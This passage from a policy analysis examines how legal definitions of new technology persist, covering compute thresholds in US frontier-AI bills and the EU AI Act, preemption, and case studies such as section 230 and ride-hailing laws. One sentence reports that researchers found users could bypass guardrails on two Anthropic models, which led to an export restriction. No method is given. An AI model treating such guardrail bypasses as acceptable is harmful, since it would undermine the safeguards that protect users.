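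Yet the same section requires the official to set each threshold so that it covers only the models and developers whose activities "present catastrophic risk". The official must take into account advances in algorithms and hardware, which justify a lower threshold if the level of risk is held constant. Suppose that in 2028 the under secretary concludes that a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations could help somebody build a weapon. The criteria would require a threshold below 8 × 10^25, but the under secretary could only set one above 10^26, and would have to leave the threshold unchanged and ask Congress for a new statute. A court could hardly interpret the section to allow a lower threshold, since "increase" has only one plausible meaning.

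The required reviews are also weighted toward increases. At least every two years, the under secretary would have to decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons, but the section does not require a finding on whether the threshold has become too high.

There are decent arguments for a one-way power. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, and they could be sure that no agency would suddenly extend the law to them. A future administration could not use the power to bring university laboratories under its supervision. Regulators also have limited staff. In comments on OpenAI's policy proposals, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a required federal assessment has real force only if the agency can keep pace with every frontier release. It counts roughly five frontier laboratories. An agency might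 keep up with five laboratories but struggle with the 200 models that Epoch AI projects.

But a one-way power would also distort lobbying. A company near the threshold could ask for an increase at every review and risk only a refusal, while the agency could not lower the threshold for people who wanted wider coverage. The rule narrows companies' duties compared with a power to move the threshold in either direction, but it does not clearly count as industry-favored, because there is no sign that companies asked for it.

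The definition also limits the bill's emergency power. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could not use this power against the 8 × 10^25 model, even if it presented the same risk.

### Who has to agree to a change

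A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would allow the threshold to be raised or lowered but make either change much harder. Developers of systems above 10^26 operations would have to join a federal evaluation program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

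A joint resolution needs the same votes in both chambers as a bill, and the president can veto it. The secretary's proposal would therefore have little more legal force than the recommendations of California's Department of Technology. An earlier Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have required the commerce secretary to send Congress recommended changes at least every two years.

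That 2024 bill also shows how copying a number can defeat a definition's purpose. It covered general-purpose models and specialized models designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear or cyber work, but only above 10^26 operations, far more than specialized biology models had used. The 2023 executive order had avoided this problem by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for biological models.

In the EU, by contrast, a change to the threshold takes effect unless legislators object. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold to keep up with advances in algorithms and hardware. The European Parliament and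 the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by three more.

The threshold also matters less in Europe because exceeding it only creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can contest. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, if the model's abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The criteria include benchmark results, the size and quality of the training data, and how many people and businesses use the model. A strong distilled model like DeepSeek's could in principle qualify, although the Commission would have to justify the decision.

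| Law or bill | Threshold | Who may change it | Direction | Legislature's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, 2024 | 10^26 | Congress, with advice from the commerce secretary | Either | Must act |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | 10^26 | Congress, on a proposal from the energy secretary | Either | Must approve |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10^26 | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | No vote needed |
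| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | European Commission | Either, and it can designate individual models | May object |

The European design gives companies less certainty, because a developer whose model took 5 × 10^24 operations cannot be sure of staying outside the stricter rules. And since the Commission can raise the threshold as well as lower it, companies and member governments can press it to loosen the law without a new vote. Still, of these four designs, only the European one lets a regulator respond to a dangerous model below the threshold.

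### Tiers based on spending

The July FRONTIER Act also changed the test for a large company. The Great American AI Act, a longer discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June, used a revenue threshold, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Like California's test, that threshold misses well-funded companies with no revenue. A LessWrong post, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which had more than $3 billion in funding and no revenue. The July bill combines revenue and spending, each over the previous 36 months and including affiliates.

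| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model it deploys; report serious incidents |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly independent audit; register |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

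Spending is a better guide than revenue to how seriously a company is pursuing advanced AI. The bill counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, and a company can't stay under the threshold by recording that spending as an asset instead of an immediate expense.

But a company must meet both conditions to be "large". The $50 million in revenue is about $17 million a year, far below the $500 million in the state laws, so it exempts few companies that sell anything. It would exempt Safe Superintelligence, which sells nothing, even if the company spent all its $3 billion. As a frontier developer, Safe Superintelligence would still have to report serious incidents, but it would have to publish a report on a model only when it deployed one.

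The spending test also doesn't keep the threshold from becoming outdated, because a company enters the lowest tier only if it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A company that spent $12 billion on a series of models, each trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, would have no duties under the bill. The Carnegie Endowment would regulate the company rather than the model for reasons like this. It also doubts that regulators could easily keep a model-based test up to date, even if a statute let them.

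### Developers, deployers and the states

Federal preemption could make a bad threshold much harder to escape. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the June draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws governing frontier model development, including rules on training, evaluation standards and conditions for release. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that its preemption would make it do more harm than good as written.

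The sponsors narrowed the clause in July. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as examples of the clause's targets. The bill would preserve general laws, protections for minors, and state rules on how "deployers and users" deploy and use AI. Most of Colorado's law on automated decisions would probably survive, including its duties on developers, because the law does not concern catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office credits the July change with winning over the advocacy group Public Knowledge.

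The split between developers and deployers is less clear here than in Colorado. The bill defines "deploy" but not "deployer", and deploying a frontier model means making it available to others. OpenAI therefore deploys a model when it releases one, whereas in Colorado the deployer would be its customer. If a state required safety tests before a chatbot's release, it could say it was regulating deployment, and OpenAI could answer that the rule was an audit duty on a developer. A court would have to decide which label fit, and OpenAI would have a strong interest in being called a developer.

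Preemption would also worsen the effects of the raise-only rule. Federal officials could not extend the law to the 8 × 10^25 model, and if a state tried to, opponents would argue that Congress had taken over the subject. The state could reasonably reply that a model below the threshold is not "frontier AI", but its power to fill the gap would then depend on another disputed definition.

OpenAI has proposed enacting the substance of the three state laws as federal law and then preempting the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. A company with that goal has a stake in both the threshold and the power to update it, because no state could correct an outdated federal threshold after preemption.

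### Anthropic's draft and the December bills

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, complained that the bill set the frontier threshold at 10^25 operations and would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, complained by contrast that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

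Sacks and Hashim could both be right, since Sacks objected to whom the draft covered and Hashim to what it required. A leading developer expects any frontier law to cover it, so a lower threshold adds little to its obligations and may burden smaller rivals, while weaker duties help it directly. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told critics it would revise the draft.

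*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals before Congress by early December. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte had not formally signed on to the new version. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing them. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let regulators limit how fast a model's abilities grow. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

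The change to preemption makes choosing a federal threshold less risky. If the revised FRONTIER Act keeps the raise-only rule, a state could still use a lower threshold of its own. Rep. Sara Jacobs similarly describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" and "built to adapt" as the technology changes (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

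The SAFE AI Act's threshold may have to change before it takes effect, because most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every 8 months, it falls almost fivefold in that time, so a threshold that was right when Congress voted could be badly wrong by the time companies had to comply. The definition would matter even more under the MONITOR Act, because it would determine whether a company needs the government's permission to release a model.

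### Restricting models without a definition

The federal government has already restricted advanced models without any statutory definition of "frontier model". On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary program for security assessments and ruled out mandatory licensing before release. Later that month the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice that a particular company needs an export license for particular items. According to Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026), the letter covered the company's Mythos and Fable models and came after researchers found that users could bypass their safety guardrails. The letter forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12, and the company restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's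 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

The Biden administration had tried to control exports with a definition instead, through a January 2025 rule requiring licenses to export the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

A letter about a named model cannot go out of date the way a threshold does, and officials can send one the day a problem appears. But a developer cannot predict whether officials will send one about its next model, and outsiders have no published test to check the decision against. Officials could also treat two equally dangerous models differently.

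The July FRONTIER Act would have limited such actions by making its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding, and the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order. These protections would apply only to frontier models. The developer of a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would be exempt from the bill's duties, but the Commerce Department could still send that developer an export letter, and the bill would give the developer no right to a hearing.

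## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table lists the main definitions, oldest first, and shows how many years the core wording of each had stayed in force as of December 2026. The count includes years after courts or agencies changed how they read that wording.

| Definition | Who sought the wording | Years it has lasted | Has its meaning moved? | Whom it favors now | What changed or ended it |
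|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Consumer report", 1970 | Unclear | 56 | Little; an agency dropped a wider reading in 2025 | Data sellers that avoid credit and hiring uses | Nothing yet |
| Email's 180-day line, 1986 | Technology companies, civil-liberties groups and the Justice Department backed the act | 40 | Yes, a court required warrants in 2010 | Almost nobody | The 2010 ruling, in practice |
| Video privacy terms, 1988 | Senators | 38 | Yes, they now cover streaming | Viewers who sue | Supreme Court ruling pending |
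| Section 230's terms, 1996 | Online services and civil-liberties groups | 30 | Yes, courts widened the immunity, then limited it | Online services of all sizes | Nothing; Congress added an exception in 2018 |
| "Information service", 1996 | Regulators and a court, for older purposes | 30 | Yes, three times from 2015 to 2024 | Broadband companies | A 2025 ruling settled the reading for now |
| Copyright "service provider", 1998 | Telephone and internet companies, in a bargain with film and music companies | 28 | Courts eased the conditions | Online services | Nothing; a 2026 ruling cut the underlying liability |
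| Swaps exclusion, 2000 | Dealers | 10 | No | Nobody | Repeal after the financial crisis |
| Nevada's "autonomous vehicle", 2011 | Google | 2 | Yes, a regulation narrowed it | Nobody | New statutes in 2013 and 2017 |
| California's driver-assistance exclusion, 2012 | Probably carmakers | 14 | A regulator rejected Uber's reading | Tesla | Nothing yet |
| Michigan's "manufacturer", 2016 draft | Carmakers | Months, as a draft | No | Nobody | Objections from technology companies |
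| Vermont's "data broker", 2018 | State officials | 8 | Not in Vermont; California narrowed the same exclusion by rule | Companies selling their own users' data | Vermont rewrote part of it in 2026 |
| Colorado's "developer" and "deployer", 2024 | Software companies | 2 | Little | Both groups, since their duties shrank | Nothing; the duties changed |
| Stablecoin terms, 2025 | Issuers and banks, for different clauses | 1 | An agency proposed and dropped a wider reading | Issuers and exchanges | Nothing yet |
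| California's "frontier model" and "large" developer, 2025 | The White House chose the computation figure; legislators raised the revenue line | 1 | No | Mid-sized developers | Under review |

Six of these definitions, all federal, have lasted 28 years or more. Companies clearly sought the wording of only two, in section 230 and the copyright safe harbor. Of the other four, the one in the video privacy law now costs companies money, and technology companies have tried for years to remove the 180-day threshold for email. Early federal definitions tend to last, but the table gives little reason to think they last because industry wrote them.

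### Four explanations

The swaps exclusion is the worst fit for the idea that industry authorship makes a definition last, because dealers got the wording they wanted and lost it within ten years. Google's first definition in Nevada lasted only two years. Authorship is a better guide to whom a definition favors at first, though who benefits can change, as it did in California, where Tesla benefits from an exclusion it probably never asked for.

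A definition could also become harder to change once other legislatures copy it, but the data-broker laws don't fit this explanation well. California took the core sentence of its definition from Vermont, and Vermont later adopted California's correction, so copying spread both the original gap and the correction.

A definition can stay in use even when no company is behind it. Congress wrote its 2018 definition of AI, which gives five alternative descriptions, largely so that the Defense Department could coordinate and budget. Aspen Digital finds that, of the four main families of AI definitions, this is the one later laws most often adopt unchanged, by citing it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed more than 80 policy and standards documents and screened 896 academic papers, found that most official definitions descend from the Organisation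 for Economic Co-operation and Development's work, and that the organisation's revisions made the line between a "model" and a "system" less clear. The data-broker gap was fixed partly because California had an agency whose job included looking for such gaps, but nobody has that job for a definition that dozens of bodies share.

Court interpretations explain a good deal about section 230 and broadband, but not California's driver-assistance exclusion, which has lasted 14 years and whose beneficiaries have changed without any court ruling on its meaning. Courts also don't reliably favor the companies. Online services gained when judges read section 230 broadly, but streaming services and furniture makers ended up in court when judges read the video privacy law broadly.

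Of the four explanations, the lack of an updating power fits the cases best, mainly because the data-broker laws come close to a controlled comparison. Both states' laws had the same gap, but California's agency could narrow it by rule, and did so more than two years before Vermont's new act takes effect. This is only one pair of states, though, and the 10^26 threshold is evidence against the explanation. The Commerce Department had the power to change that number for about 15 months, and its one proposal kept it. Dickinson describes a likely reason, which is that procedure has made rulemaking so slow and legally risky that agencies often avoid it.

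Whether a definition was enacted by a federal or state legislature may matter more than any of these factors. Every federal definition in the table enacted before 2001 still had its core wording eight years later. Within eight years of enacting theirs, Nevada had replaced its definition twice and Vermont had rewritten part of its own.

Legislators also seem to find it easier to change what a definition triggers than to change the definition. Congress added an exception to section 230 and a new form of consent to the video privacy law without changing the defined terms in either. Colorado kept its two roles and repealed most of the duties. This is probably because a fight over one duty involves the people who bear it, while changing a shared term reopens debate over every clause that uses it. Counting the years a definition has survived therefore overstates how locked in the law is.

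### What larger studies find

Fourteen cases can't establish how often any of this happens. The best general evidence on how long laws last is Maltzman and Shipan's *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), which examines why Congress amends some major laws soon after passage and leaves others untouched. It finds that laws written by diverse coalitions are less durable than laws written by strong, unified ones. Divided government and ideological disagreement between the House and Senate at the time of enactment affect the odds of amendment, and so do later politics and court actions. A summary of their follow-up project on Grantome, a database of research grants, reports that Congress amends laws sooner if they were passed under divided government.

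By that finding, the seven federal definitions in the table from before 2001 should have been fragile, because all of them became law when the president's party did not control both chambers of Congress. Only the swaps exclusion has been removed. The most likely explanation is that the researchers studied amendments to laws, and Congress can amend a law several times without changing its definitions. Their result is therefore a poor guide to how long definitions last, though it does suggest that a bipartisan deal on AI might soon be amended.

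*Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez 2014) is the most careful study of who copies business drafts. It examines the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group in which companies and mostly Republican state legislators write model bills together. A leaked ALEC document listed 231 laws that states had based on its models in 1995. Hertel-Fernandez compared the totals for 49 states with a survey of how legislators spent their time. The statistical model predicted 14 such laws in the state whose legislators spent the smallest share of their time on policy, and about two in the state whose legislators spent the largest. The median state passed three.

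The pattern also held for individual legislators. Among 1,236 legislators in ten states, those with no committee leadership post were predicted to take about 17 percent of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7 percent for those with three or more posts, because committee leaders usually have staff who can research a bill. The gap was wider among conservatives, with no clear effect among the most liberal legislators. So ALEC's drafts helped legislators who already liked the policy but lacked the means to write it. The data cover a single year, and Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that they can't show what the same legislators would have done with more staff.

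In a broader count published in 2019, USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity reported that at least 10,000 state and federal bills had been copied almost entirely from model bills over eight years. More than 2,100 of them became law, and more than 4,000 benefited industry. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *About this report*, reporters collected over 2,100 model bills and used software to compare them with nearly 1 million real ones. The software scored each match out of 100 by the strings of words the two texts shared, and the reporters counted only scores of 80 or more. They estimated that legislators had probably copied another 10,000 bills less closely.

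That is a lot of copying, but the count leaves out model bills that groups kept private, as Workday did with its own, and bills that reworded a model's ideas. The reporters also gave no passage rate for ordinary bills, so the one-in-five figure doesn't show whether copying helps a bill pass. The interviews may be more relevant to definitions, because a sponsor who doesn't know who chose a bill's wording is unlikely to ask what it leaves out. Of more than 50 sponsors, 20 said they did not know where their bill came from or claimed to have written at least part of it.

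### The ride-hailing laws

The laws on Uber and Lyft offer a partial check on the four explanations, which were suggested by other cases. Cities had traditionally regulated taxis, and more than 100 banned or suspended the new services. The companies instead wanted states to create a separate category, which California regulators had named "transportation network company" in 2013.

Colorado passed the first such statute in 2014. By June 2017, 48 states and the District of Columbia had passed some kind of law on transportation network companies, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Legislation*. A few of these laws dealt only with insurance. In about 2018, the law professor Gali Racabi counted 45 states whose laws went beyond insurance, 42 whose laws overrode local rules, and 32 whose laws addressed whether drivers were employees.

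*Informational lobbying, information asymmetry, and the adoption of the ride-hailing model policy* (Wen, 2024) reports that Uber and Lyft joined ALEC and drafted a model bill in December 2014. *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018), a report from two worker-advocacy groups, says that both companies renounced ALEC that same year, though ALEC did circulate a model. The drafting in individual states is better documented. Emails reviewed by Borkholder and colleagues indicate that Uber wrote or co-wrote the first drafts in Ohio and Oregon, and a Florida senator's staff sent Uber a draft they called "our Uber language". An Ohio sponsor said that Lyft, the taxi industry and others had helped too (Insurance Journal, *Uber Winning Support in States for Classifying Drivers as Contractors*, 2015).

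Wen compared the model with 86 laws from 49 states and found an average similarity of 0.68, where 1 means identical. Any two laws on ride-hailing will share vocabulary, so this doesn't mean that legislators copied 68 percent of the text. The differences between states are more informative. A large increase in the number of ride-hailing lobbyists roughly quadrupled the predicted similarity where the legislature held no public hearing, but raised it by only 9 percent where it held one. Well-staffed legislatures and heavy local news coverage also weakened the lobbyists' effect. States that hold hearings may be warier to begin with, but the result fits what Hertel-Fernandez found with different data.

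The laws changed drivers' status in two ways. Utah's statute declares that a driver is an independent contractor, not an employee. Under North Dakota's, the company does not "control, direct, or manage" its drivers unless a written contract provides otherwise, which weakens the main argument that they are employees under the usual legal test. Employees get a minimum wage, unemployment insurance and similar protections, which the experts cited by Borkholder and colleagues estimate would cost the companies 30 percent of operating expenses. In 2015 Alaska's labor department told Uber it had to pay workers' compensation taxes as an employer. Two years later the legislature passed a law making drivers non-employees.

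Local rules fared no better. Austin required fingerprint checks for drivers, and its voters kept the requirement in 2016 after Uber and Lyft had spent $8.6 million campaigning against the city's rules. In May 2017 the Texas legislature nullified Austin's rules and those of other cities. Illinois instead let cities set stricter rules than the state's, but not more lenient ones. According to Mobility Lab, a statewide bill in Oregon collapsed after The New York Times revealed that Uber had used software to avoid city inspectors.

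These definitions are as clearly industry-favored as any in the table, because the companies wanted them and there were real alternatives, which Austin and Alaska had already adopted. They have also lasted where opposition was strongest. California's voters approved contractor status in a 2020 ballot measure that the companies backed, and the state's highest court upheld it in 2024. Opponents had complained that the measure limited the legislature's power to change it (Fortune (2024)).

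Drivers have since gained protections without a change in the definition. Minnesota and Washington set pay floors and required benefits by statute, and drivers won similar terms through legal settlements in Massachusetts and New York (Bloomberg Government's *Gig Drivers Unionize Without Employee Status Under State Plans*). In 2025 California let drivers bargain collectively across the industry while remaining contractors. According to the law firm Jackson Lewis, a state board found in August 2026 that a union had the support of at least 30 percent of the state's more than 100,000 active drivers. Illinois has become the third state with such a law (CHRO Association's *Platform Worker Unionization Gains Ground in the States* (2026)). As in Colorado, legislators kept the contested definition and changed its legal consequences.

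### How far to trust a list of famous cases

These cases show that lock-in happens and how, but not how common it is, because people mostly write about early definitions that lasted or failed spectacularly. If legislatures quietly replaced 90 of 100 early definitions within five years, scholars who studied only the ten survivors and one that had contributed to a financial crisis would wrongly conclude that early definitions nearly always last. The table includes several failures, but Nevada's law is well known for being the first of its kind, and the swaps exclusion for its connection to AIG.

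A better test would follow every law on one technology, including those nobody remembers. The ride-hailing laws would suit this, since nearly every state passed one within a few years. However, Wen's data stop in 2019 and measure how closely each law followed the model when it passed, not how long the wording survived.

Another problem is that nobody can observe the law a legislature would have passed without the lobbying. A rival bill or an earlier draft shows that an alternative existed, but that alternative might have failed without the lobbying too, or worked badly if passed. Alaska comes closer than most cases to a real comparison because its labor department had applied the ordinary rule before the legislature replaced it. But if that rule had stayed, Uber might have left the state instead of paying the tax.

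Industry was also divided in these cases. Carmakers fought Google, banks fought crypto exchanges, and taxi companies fought Uber. In Michigan, a rival with its own lobbyists did keep the definition fair. But Wen found that taxi lobbyists weakened the effect of ride-hailing lobbyists only slightly, much less than a public hearing did. Model bills can also get around divisions among businesses. Hertel-Fernandez notes that broad business associations tend to take bland positions to avoid offending members, whereas ALEC's separate task forces let particular companies pursue the bills they want.

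### Whether narrow definitions are prudent

Defining a new technology narrowly can be reasonable, whoever asks for it. Legislators know little at that stage, and a mistake in a narrow law affects fewer people. Dickinson adds that the knowledge needed to write good rules is scattered and keeps changing, so lawmakers end up writing rules before the issues are settled. Broad duties can also hurt the wrong companies. Dickinson's example is a 2024 Mississippi law requiring social networks to verify users' ages, after which the small network Bluesky withdrew from the state. The video privacy law's broad wording has had similar side effects.

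Vermont returned after eight years to widen its narrow definition. The common argument that legislatures rarely do this, because the companies a narrow definition exempts will fight to keep it, is sometimes true.

A stronger reply is that Dickinson's argument for restraint depends on general law remaining available to deal with harm. Vermont's 2018 act left it available, so a company that was not a "data broker" still had to obey every other law, and other states could go further. The swaps exclusion barred regulators from most of the market and overrode state gambling laws. Many ride-hailing laws replaced both the general test for who is an employee and the cities' own rules. A narrow definition is a cautious choice in a law like Vermont's, but it is hard to call the swaps and ride-hailing laws restrained, because legislators who knew little about a new business exempted it from rules that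 already worked for everyone else.

Legislators who are unsure can also add a sunset clause, like those proposed for section 230, so that companies have to win a vote to keep the wording. But as Maltzman and Shipan point out in their project summary, people who expect a law to change soon have less reason to spend money complying with it.
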